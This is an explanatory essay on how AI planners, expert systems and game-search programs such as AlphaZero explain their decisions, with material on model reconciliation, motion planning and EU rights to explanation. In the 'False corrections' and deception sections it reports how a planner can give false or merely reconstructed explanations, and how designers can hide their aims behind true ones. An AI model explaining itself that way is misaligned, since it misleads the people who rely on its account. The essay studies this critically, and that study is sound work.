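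A robot can avoid explanations by doing what the commander expects, but in the study's tasks this led to much worse routes. The robot's best routes had a plan cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, while routes that already looked best to the commander had a plan cost of 16.

*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that included a comparison group. Participants planned a truck's journey to deliver a package from city A to city E. The instructions gave the truck's fuel consumption as one gallon per mile, but the true figure was two. At one gallon per mile the truck could have driven straight there, but at two it had to refuel at city C or it would stall on the way.

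After making a plan, participants learned that their instructions contained errors. One group saw an explanation of what was wrong, in text and animation. The other learned only which of their actions were wrong. Of the 35 people who saw the explanation, 32 (91%) corrected their plans, compared with 9 of the 37 (24%) who did not see it. The explanation group also answered an average of six out of eight comprehension questions correctly.

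Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 28 who failed to make a valid plan at first or made one that needed no explanation. They acknowledged that this may have left them with unusually good planners, but they applied the same criteria to both groups, and the difference between the groups is large. The result supports the idea that people need the missing fact more than they need to know where they went wrong. The experiment doesn't test the search for a smallest set, because there was only one mistake to correct and the researchers wrote the explanation by hand.

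### When the questioner's model is unknown

All the definitions require the questioner's model, which the experimenters could supply because they had created the mistakes themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues argued that it is realistic to assume this model is known for rescue teams, who start with a shared blueprint. The assumption is less realistic for a robot that assists someone at home. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it would be cumbersome for people to give such a robot their entire mental model.

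If the planner can narrow the questioner's model down to a few candidates, it can look for one explanation that works for all of them, which Sarwar calls a conformant explanation. A dispatcher who expected a cost of 3 may have missed only the weight limit, or both the limit and A's absence. Mentioning both facts covers either case, but the dispatcher may already know about A's absence.

The planner can also estimate how much someone knows from the alternative, or foil, they suggest. In *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) represent levels of expertise by removing details from the planner's task model. The full model represents an expert, and the versions with the most details removed represent a lay person. If a foil would fail in the full model, the person who suggested it must have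 a model that lacks the detail that makes it fail. The program looks for the smallest set of details that would rule the foil out.

In one example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock. An observer with no technical knowledge asks why it didn't go straight to the rock, and is told that sampling requires a battery level above 75%. An engineer who already knows this asks why the rover didn't recharge from its solar panels on the way, and is told that the panels are not active. In a larger rover problem, the program needed two corrections to rule out the questioner's alternative plan, whereas supplying every detail the person might have lacked would have taken 55.

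A foil is less informative if a person holds false beliefs as well as lacking details. To remedy this, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed giving the full facts about each detail in the explanation, so that the foil fails whatever else the person believes.

They also tested whether less detailed explanations are easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle game whose rules they had to discover, and received an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. Half saw the complete state and rules, and half saw a version with most details removed. The group that saw fewer details finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1). With only 14 people in each group, these averages are only suggestive. The program chose which details to show based on the failed move, without estimating the student's expertise,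 so the experiment tested brevity more than personalisation.

A more direct method is for the planner to ask the dispatcher, "Did you know that the bridge has a weight limit?" before deciding what else to mention. The assistive-robotics paper uses a dialogue to find and explain differences between what the robot and the person know, without building a model of the person. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by having the questioner add constraints to the planner's own task.

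### When the planner is the one who is wrong

Vasileiou and colleagues also list the assumption that the system's model is correct and complete and only the user's can contain mistakes. If the planner still has the old weight limit after engineers have strengthened the bridge, model reconciliation would replace the dispatcher's true belief with a false one. The explanation would still be complete by definition, because the plan would be the best one in the dispatcher's updated model.

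Chakraborti and colleagues partly allowed for this, noting that the person may dispute a correction and use further dialogue to update the planner's model instead. A short explanation makes a correction easier to dispute. "B is too heavy for the bridge" gives one fact as the basis for the whole plan. A dispatcher can reject that fact at once if they have seen the engineers' notice, but otherwise they have no reason to object.

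### False corrections

Even a planner with a correct model could mislead people in this way, because the equation for a complete explanation doesn't require corrections to be true. Only a separate requirement, that corrections agree with the planner's own model, rules out false ones. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out that a planner without this requirement could deceive people.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* shows how a planner can come to give a false explanation. Suppose the dispatcher doesn't know that A is away. The true explanation of B's trip round the ring road then needs two corrections, that A is away and that B is too heavy for the bridge. The false correction "the bridge is closed" would explain the trip on its own, so a search for the fewest corrections would prefer it. The dispatcher may then send A round the ring road needlessly when it comes back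 the next day.

In their example, a robot takes a roundabout route to photograph a swimming pool. To explain the route, it can truthfully report rubble in two places, or it can falsely deny that there is a door between the engine room and the pool. They later dropped the requirement that the plan be the best one in the system's own model, so the method now searches for beliefs that would make any given plan look good. A haulage firm that charged by the mile could use it to justify taking the ring road, by telling a customer that the van was too heavy for the bridge when it wasn't.

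Recent experiments with other kinds of AI system suggest that people do not reliably notice false explanations. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an AI fact-checker that explains its verdicts. When it labelled a false claim as true, people who read its explanation became more likely to believe and share the claim. When they also saw a correct explanation from Snopes, a fact-checking website, the wrong explanation offset some of the correct one's effect.

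In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 people with a high-school education to judge a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. With no explanation, participants judged 57.3% of the answers correct. With an explanation that argued only for the answer, they judged 66.0% correct.

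However, more of the answers they accepted were right. Palod and colleagues defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the group with no explanation had the highest, at 47.3%. The accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 58% of the wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 53% without one. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is roughly five answers. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 53.8% without an explanation.

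A planner could help in the same way by mentioning what would count against its plan. For example, it could add that B should take the bridge if the weight limit no longer applies.

### Replies to the charge of deception

Chakraborti and Kambhampati replied that a planner will not tell such lies by accident, because someone has to program it to. Lying is also harder to compute, because a truthful search moves towards one known model, while there are far more false models to consider. This gives some reassurance about careless designers, but a dishonest designer could still program a planner to lie.

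They made an exception for omissions. A truthful program that minimises its explanations leaves known misconceptions in place when they don't affect the plan. The dispatcher who hears only about the weight limit still doesn't know the label rule, and may find out when a van arrives for a parcel that nobody is allowed to load. The program can make this worse by asking questions, since it can use any gaps it finds in someone's knowledge to keep its explanations short.

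*Truthful AI* (2021) describes ways to get some of the benefits of a falsehood without telling one. A system can add a caveat to a simplified statement, or consistently refuse to discuss certain matters. The planner could tell the dispatcher, "There are other new rules, but they don't affect this delivery." This adds only one sentence and lets the dispatcher decide whether to ask about the other rules.

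Another reply is that some lies benefit everyone, including the person deceived. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to judge imaginary rescue scenarios in which one teammate misled another for the good of the team. Participants were split between approval and disapproval. About 60% approved of giving a false but convenient explanation to a robot teammate. Support for lying to a human largely disappeared once participants learned that the human would find out.

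The researchers compared this with medicine, where support for deceiving patients has declined. They suggested that people should not be deceived unless they have consented in advance to the possibility. They also noted that people and machines usually interact repeatedly, so a lie that helps once may do more harm later by reducing trust. A dispatcher who is told that the bridge is closed and then finds it open will have less reason to trust the planner's answer about the weight limit.

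It also isn't enough for every correction to be true. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) argued that a true explanation of a machine's behaviour can distract people from its designer's aims. In their experiment, 120 people chose routes for robots. The designer wanted people to see advertisements, which made the task longer. The designer had therefore arranged obstacles and altered the robots so that the recommended route always passed some advertisements. An explanation such as "the robot is too wide for the other gap" was true, but the gap was narrow because the designer had put boxes there.

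Caglar and colleagues extended model reconciliation to reveal this. Their program adds corrections that show every best plan serves the designer's goal, then identifies a change to the starting state that would have prevented this. They thought an outside program would have to provide such explanations, because designers may prefer to hide their influence.

When there were two routes, people who heard only about the robot chose the one without advertisements 55.8% of the time. Unexpectedly, those who also heard about the designer's goal chose it only 18.3% of the time. They also had the most trust in both the robot and the designer. Caglar and colleagues suspected that the advertisements, at about four seconds each, were too short to bother anyone, and that some participants had taken the designer's goal as an instruction. One participant wrote that anyone who chose the route without advertisements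 "might be failing the brief".

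## When the algorithm's steps are what the questioner needs

A planner can justify its plan by correcting someone's understanding of the task only if no other plan is better. Many planners can't guarantee this. Suppose one sends van A to the customer by the ring road, at a cost of 6, on a day when A could have crossed the bridge at a cost of 3. The dispatcher knows all the facts and asks why A didn't take the bridge.

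A takes the ring road because of how the planner searches. Nothing in the task rules out the bridge, which is the shorter route and can bear A's weight. The planner uses depth-first search, which means it follows one line of action as far as it can before trying another. At each step it goes down a fixed list of actions for A (load, drive on along the ring road, drive over the bridge, unload) and takes the first one that is possible and leads to a new state. Once A has the parcel, the planner tries the ring road first because it comes before the bridge on the list. That route leads to a complete plan, and the planner returns the first plan it finds.

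Methods that look for the reason in the task give bad answers here. In model reconciliation, the only corrections that would make the ring road look best are false, such as "the bridge is closed". Removing details from the task one at a time could wrongly attribute the detour to the cost of driving, since the two routes would cost the same if driving were free.

A true and useful answer would be "The planner stopped at the first plan it found, and yours is cheaper." The dispatcher can then send A over the bridge and ask a programmer to make the planner keep searching. This answer gives one fact about the algorithm and leaves out the list of states the planner visited.

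### Robots that miss a better route

Missed alternatives are common in motion planning, which works out how a robot should move its body through space. A motion planner looks for a trajectory ξ with the lowest cost *C* that satisfies a set of constraints *H*, such as reaching the target without hitting anything:

min *C*[ξ] subject to *H*

The range of possible movements is so large and irregular that planners often rely on shortcuts, and a person watching the robot may see a better movement than the one the planner chose. Brandão, Canal and colleagues point out in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* that a planner may choose trajectory A over B because it "did not find B", even though B is better by the planner's own measure. To give the person something to act on, their programs search for a change to the algorithm's settings that would have led it to B.

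In one simulation, a robot had to reach a shelf, and its planner had ten seconds to find a route. The planner found a rough solution quickly and improved it for as long as it ran. The researchers, playing the part of the user, asked why the robot didn't go round the left side of a table. Their program ran the planner again with a much longer limit, until its solution came close to the suggested route. This took about 30 seconds, so the explanation was that the planner had run out of time and would have found the suggested route if given 30 seconds.

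A second planner started from a rough trajectory and improved it step by step. It had to move the robot's arm from above a table to below it. It started with a straight line between the two positions and failed. The program then tried random starting trajectories until one worked, and reported that the original starting trajectory had caused the failure. If none had worked, it would have reported that the problem was either impossible or hard.

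When a user of this second planner suggests an alternative, the program mentions the algorithm only if no other explanation applies. It first checks whether the suggestion breaks a constraint and, if so, looks for a similar trajectory that doesn't. It then compares costs. If the planner's own trajectory has a lower cost, the program gives that as the reason. Otherwise, it replies that the planner would have needed a starting trajectory closer to the user's.

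Brandão and colleagues showed explanations from four such simulations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation, compared with 4 for the reasons participants' usual planners give when they fail. This comparison is loose because it sets prepared examples against participants' memories of their own work.

The comments are more informative. Three participants wanted the explanation about time to include why the other route takes longer to find, for example because it leads through a narrow passage. The passage is part of the task, so a full answer would describe both the task and the algorithm. Three also commented that the second planner should have tried several starting trajectories by default, so they would have preferred a better planner to an explanation of its failure.

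### What developers ask

People who build planners need such answers more regularly. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts on planning for many robots at once and collected questionnaires from ten. The experts' work included warehouses, mines and computer games. A warehouse can have thousands of robots that constantly need new routes, so its planners use fast methods that find good routes but not always the best. Participants said that most real problems are solved this way, and the researchers concluded that explanations of real behaviour will most often have to concern the algorithm.

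Four of the questionnaire participants wanted to be able to ask why an algorithm takes so long to find a path on a particular map. Other questions were about why one heuristic works better than another. Possible answers included a state the planner had wrongly discarded, a priority order it had imposed on the robots, and a bug in a particular line of code. One expert said a detailed explanation should cover how states "were expanded, and the heuristic values for example". FF's search trace, which was useless to the dispatcher, contains this information.

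Even so, the experts didn't want a complete trace. With hundreds of robots, they sometimes had little intuition for what a good solution would look like. They described how one robot blocking a path can delay a second, which delays others, until an entire area is congested. The useful explanation identifies the event that started the congestion. A developer's request therefore still fits the description by Fox and colleagues, since it seeks a missing piece of knowledge, in this case about the program.

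These findings come from a small group of mostly researchers and developers, and nobody counted the questions that arise in daily work. These experts also expected other people to need facts about the task. A developer can change the planner, but warehouse and game designers can change the map, so a warehouse designer may want to know which corridor causes congestion, and a game designer may want to know which part of the map has the wrong travel cost.

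Developers and users of expert systems also have different needs. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* lists four purposes of explanation in medical systems: finding errors during development, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. A good argument for the advice may be enough to persuade or teach someone, but a developer can't find an error without knowing what the program did.

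### A line of reasoning the system did not follow

Justifying a decision means giving reasons to think it is a good one, while explaining how it came about means giving the causes that led the system to it. The depth-first planner's trip round the ring road has causes but no justification. A decision can also have a justification that did not cause it. If a program picks van A because A is first on the fleet list, the weight limit on the bridge justifies the choice but played no part in it.

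Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, deliberately separate a system's explanation from its reasoning. In reconstructive explanation, a second program builds an argument for the conclusion after the system has reached it. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning that the system followed from the "line of explanation" that the user receives. If the reasoning is too complicated for the user, the explanation can take a simpler route to the same conclusion.

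Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a program of this kind called RIETO. It explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe, and it never consults a record of how the planner made them. When someone asks why a plan includes a certain value, such as a cutting speed, RIETO looks for rules that meet four criteria:

1. The rule's conclusion concerns the value in question.
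2. The rule's conditions hold for this part and this machine.
3. The rule's conclusion agrees with the plan as a whole.
4. The rule fits the case more closely than other rules that meet the first three criteria.

In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO replies that this is the recommended size for cuts of medium thickness. The user can then ask for the reason for the recommendation and for its source, a basic textbook on lathes.

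Wick defended reconstruction partly by arguing that human experts do it too. They forget many details of how they solved a problem, so they explain it by combining what they remember with textbook knowledge. He suggested that the freedom to draw on both may be part of what makes human explanations good.

Kühn and Birk add that an independent argument can expose a bad plan. If the applicable rules all support a different value from the one in the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan's value. A user can also propose an alternative, and RIETO lists the arguments on each side. For the van that went round the ring road, a program like this would correctly report to the dispatcher that every argument supports the bridge, but it couldn't explain why the planner had missed it.

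The obvious objection to reconstruction is that it deceives people. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list fidelity as the first requirement. They held that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so a program should compose its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. Prewritten text may stop being true when someone changes the system.

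Kühn and Birk accepted the objection for developers, who need to check that the system uses its knowledge correctly. For everyone else, they argued, the plan and the explanation should each be judged by how close they come to the solution that works best in practice. An explanation that favours a better solution than the planner's helps the user more than one that faithfully justifies the planner's mistake. They also thought it reasonable to assume that RIETO would usually favour the better solution, since it examines one detail at a time and can use knowledge that the planner had to ignore. They did not test this assumption, and acknowledged that the third criterion introduces a bias towards the plan.

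Their reply works for someone who only has to judge the current plan, but less well for someone who will rely on the system again. Suppose the dispatcher asks why the program that picks from the fleet list chose A today, and the explanation is that A is light enough for the bridge. This is true, but the dispatcher wrongly concludes from it that the program takes weight into account, and stops checking its choices. The next day someone re-sorts the list, B comes first, and a parcel that could have crossed the bridge goes round the ring road.

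Much of the harm comes from presenting a justification as a report of how the program made its choice. The program could avoid this by replying, "A was the better choice because only A can use the bridge, but I picked it because it was first on the list." The dispatcher then knows that today's plan is sound, but that the same method may produce a bad plan tomorrow.

### A refused phone contract

Someone who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know how the system reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in court documents, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority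 ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to provide it. The company, which had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more.

In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the company. The company still gave CK no more information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had received enough. She took the case to an administrative court in Vienna, which found clear signs that the company's information was wrong. According to that information, CK had a very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

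An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should at least receive the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were assigned the same value. To let her check these, the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

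The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. The court reasoned that these rights don't fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for the decision, so CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

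The judges also ruled that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the process even if it is complex. Fox and colleagues had rejected listing an algorithm's steps on similar grounds, but the judgment also requires the explanation to reflect the criteria the company actually used. A persuasive argument that CK is a poor credit risk would not comply if the company had used other criteria, and it could lead her to dispute the wrong point. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company had to explain the difference.

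The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. An invented example is "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years." This is a contrastive explanation in which the foil is the contract she didn't get, and it doesn't require giving her the formula or the steps. To be faithful, it has to come from changing the data and rerunning the real scoring procedure.

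Such an answer can still leave out something that a person challenging a decision needs. The expert's examples of personal data that might affect a score included date of birth, address and sex. If sex had lowered CK's score, she might want to contest its use, but a statement about her address would not tell her that sex had played a part. The court also only suggested this kind of answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court has to decide the dispute itself.

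A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the protected information, possibly including the formula, to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. An authority that has the formula can also check a short explanation against it, which CK could not do.

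### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

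High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Unlike the GDPR provisions in CK's case, which concern decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also covers a loan refusal by a bank employee who has looked at a score. The explanation must cover the part the score played and the main elements of the employee's decision, so an account of the scoring program alone would not be enough.

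In July 2026 an EU amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new schedule concerns the obligations in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not appear to cover it, and the right should have applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

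A company could argue, however, that the right in Article 86 has no practical effect yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is among the postponed parts. Until those rules apply, someone in CK's position can rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated, but a person whose loan was refused by an employee may have to go to court to find out whether Article 86 already protects them.

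### Which kind of answer to give

One way to find the reason for a decision is to imagine replacing the algorithm with another that solves the same task properly. If the decision would have to stay the same, the reason is in the task, as with the choice of van A over van B. A replacement for the depth-first planner would not take the trip round the ring road, so an explanation of that trip has to mention the search. Credit scores usually depend on the algorithm too. Two agencies can reasonably score the same person differently, and only the procedure that one of them used can explain its result.

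What the questioner intends to do matters as well. A dispatcher deciding whether to approve today's plan can manage with facts about the task. The same dispatcher needs to know about the fleet list before leaving the program to run unsupervised, even if all its choices so far have been good. This suggests a rule:

- Answer from the task if the task favours the decision and the questioner wants to judge the plan or change something in the world.
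- Answer from the procedure the system actually applied if the task does not favour the decision, or if the questioner wants to repair the system, predict what it will do or contest the result. Include only the parts that bear on what they can do.

The rule is harder to apply when the system can't determine whether the task favours its decision. A planner that missed a good plan the first time may also miss one when it plans around the dispatcher's suggestion, so the second plan may be more expensive even if there is a cheaper way to carry out the suggestion. A truthful explanation can then claim only that the planner found nothing cheaper in the time it had, not that the dispatcher's idea is worse.

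## Systems that search with learned evaluations

FF's score for a state is the length of a relaxed plan, which a dispatcher with enough time could check on paper. Many newer systems guide their search with a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numbers that training has adjusted. Nobody decided what each number should stand for. Fox and colleagues wanted planners to translate such scores into terms the user understands, but that may not be possible when the score comes from a neural network.

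The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

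### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces an estimate of the game's result and a probability for each legal move. The probabilities are a first guess at which move is best. The program uses both outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the tree stores the network's probability *P*(*s*, *a*), the number of times the search has tried the move *N*(*s*, *a*), and the average result it has found after that move *Q*(*s*, *a*).

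The search consists of many short simulations. Each has four steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for a successor of AlphaZero:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the result, *v*. If the game has ended there, AlphaZero uses the true result under the rules instead.
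4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path and updates every move on it, counting the result from the side of the player who made the move.

The score in the selection step is:

score = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(total visits to all moves in *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The constant *c* sets how much the first guess counts. The backup step replaces *Q* with (*N* × *Q* + *v*) / (*N* + 1) and then adds 1 to *N*.

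In an invented example with *c* = 1, the program has run 100 simulations on a position with three possible moves. Results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | First guess *P* | Visits *N* | Average result *Q* | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.5 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Y | 0.3 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Z | 0.2 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The next simulation goes through Z, which has the lowest average but which the program has tried only ten times. If the network estimates 0.15 for the new position, Z's average falls to 0.45 and its score to 0.62, so the simulation after that goes through X. When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In chess it examines about 80,000 positions a second, so a one-minute search covers nearly five million.

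### "It had the most visits"

If asked why it played X, AlphaZero could report that X had 60 visits, Y had 30 and Z had 10. This answer has the same defect as FF's "it had the lower estimate", because every move AlphaZero plays in a match is the one with the most visits.

The counts also may not show why a move got few visits, which matters to someone who suggested Z. The search may have examined the move and found bad results, which give the program evidence against it. Or the network's first guess may have been so low that the search hardly looked at the move, in which case the program has almost no evidence against it.

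Real systems have produced answers like this. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that explains its moves in any of more than 1,400 games. The program has no neural network and evaluates positions by simulating games. Its explanation of one move in Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe was that another move had a very slightly higher chance of winning but a "worse visit count, which influenced the result".

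In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), the program played a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning and reported that 95 other moves had higher estimates. The best of these was 45.09 points higher, at 100%. The program's explanation for not playing it was its slightly worse "AMAF score", which measures how well a move does when played at any point in the simulated games. Presumably the program had tried the move too few times for the 100% estimate to be reliable, but the explanation did not include this.

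In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions from a recorded search tree. The task was FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. Asked why the agent went left, the model replied that left "had the highest Average Value among all possible actions" and gave the number of visits, 363. It did not mention where the holes were. It also gave the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The risk of going left was 58.4%, so down was safer than left according to the first figure but riskier according to the second.

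Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions but did not test its answers on users. The system identified the type of question in 18 cases and the action being asked about in 15. Fifteen answers passed every content check, but the checks covered only whether an answer mentioned the key evidence, so an answer that contradicted itself could pass.

The way the system handles neglected moves is more promising. If the tree contains too little about the alternative the user has in mind, the program runs more simulations from that point before it answers. Fox and colleagues had proposed much the same approach for planners. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate this part separately.

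Better control over the evidence given to a language model makes its answers more accurate. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied paratransit, a service that assigns vehicles to individual trip requests. Their program turns a question into a logical formula, checks the formula against the search tree and passes only the result to a language model, which puts it into words. On 620 questions, the answers scored 72% for factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone. The scores compare the answers with ones the researchers had written, so they don't show whether a dispatcher would find the answers useful.

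### Answering with a line of play

The search tree contains moves as well as statistics. When someone asks "Why not my move?", the program can show the opponent's best reply, the reply to that, and so on. This answers a contrastive question in terms of the game, so the questioner needs to know the rules but not how the search works.

Some lines of play in a search reach the end of the game. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, Kowalski and colleagues' program explained a move by reporting that it "leads to a proven win in 2 turns" and listing the likely moves. Anyone with a board can check this, because the rules determine who has won and the answer does not depend on an estimate.

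Most lines in chess stop long before checkmate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed AlphaZero's lines to grandmasters who had first chosen their own moves. In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on e3 either way, but AlphaZero benefits from having drawn the black pawn to h6.

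In AlphaZero's line against the grandmaster's move, Black exchanges a pair of knights, moves the other knight to the edge of the board and advances the f-pawn. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". They wrote that with the pawn on h6, Black's advance is "not great" and White has a target to attack.

Schut and colleagues confirmed that the pawn mattered. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a bishop and a knight worth 6 together. White is better with the black pawn on h6 but lost without it. Comparing the position with and without the pawn is the same kind of test as removing the weight limit from the van task and planning again.

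But AlphaZero output only a list of moves. The grandmaster worked out the reason from it, as Fox and colleagues had to do with the plans for the two rovers. A weaker player could read the same list and see nothing wrong with putting the bishop on e3 at once.

The line also ends with the verdict "White is slightly better". If someone asks why, the program can only give the number from its network. By contrast, the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played against scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. A program that scores positions this way could report that White is ahead because Black's king is exposed.

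Stockfish's search also scored a move by the position at the end of a single line, the one with best play by both sides. AlphaZero's *Q* is an average over all the positions the search has examined after a move. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel out. But no single line then accounts for AlphaZero's evaluation of a move. A reply such as "I rejected your move because of this line" can therefore overstate the line's part in the decision, even when it is good chess advice.

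MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns how the game works. AlphaZero uses the rules to compute exactly which position follows a move, while MuZero's search uses a network's predictions, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains. The positions in its search tree are lists of numbers, and the search can continue past the end of a game without detecting that the game is over. In chess, a person can still check MuZero's planned moves by replaying them on a real board, but in a task without written rules they could check them only by trying them out.

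Model reconciliation needs a task model that people can read, and MuZero does not have one. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that the method is still relevant to systems that learn from experience, but they found very little work on adapting it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A line of play explains one move in one position, but someone who wants to play more like AlphaZero needs to know what its good moves have in common. *M2-PALE* (2026) criticises most methods for explaining such agents because they concentrate on individual decisions and leave out the broader strategy.

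*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. This method finds only concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack, in a study published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

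They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training. From the search tree for each position they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and at least one worse line. They ran the positions in both lines through the network and recorded the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, *z*⁺ for the preferred line and *z*⁻ for the worse one. Then they looked for a list of weights, *v*, that tells the lines apart:

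minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

The weighted sum *v* · *z* must be at least as high in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step. For something that a good line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, keeps most of the weights at zero. Each *v* that satisfies the conditions is a candidate concept.

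The researchers checked whether each candidate concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained the early version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

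Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the lines | Correct afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
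| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues called this a proof of concept, which seems right. With only about four puzzles per concept in each round, a difference in difficulty could change the result. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange-looking moves, although the researchers thought that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this. The researchers made that comparison when teaching the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

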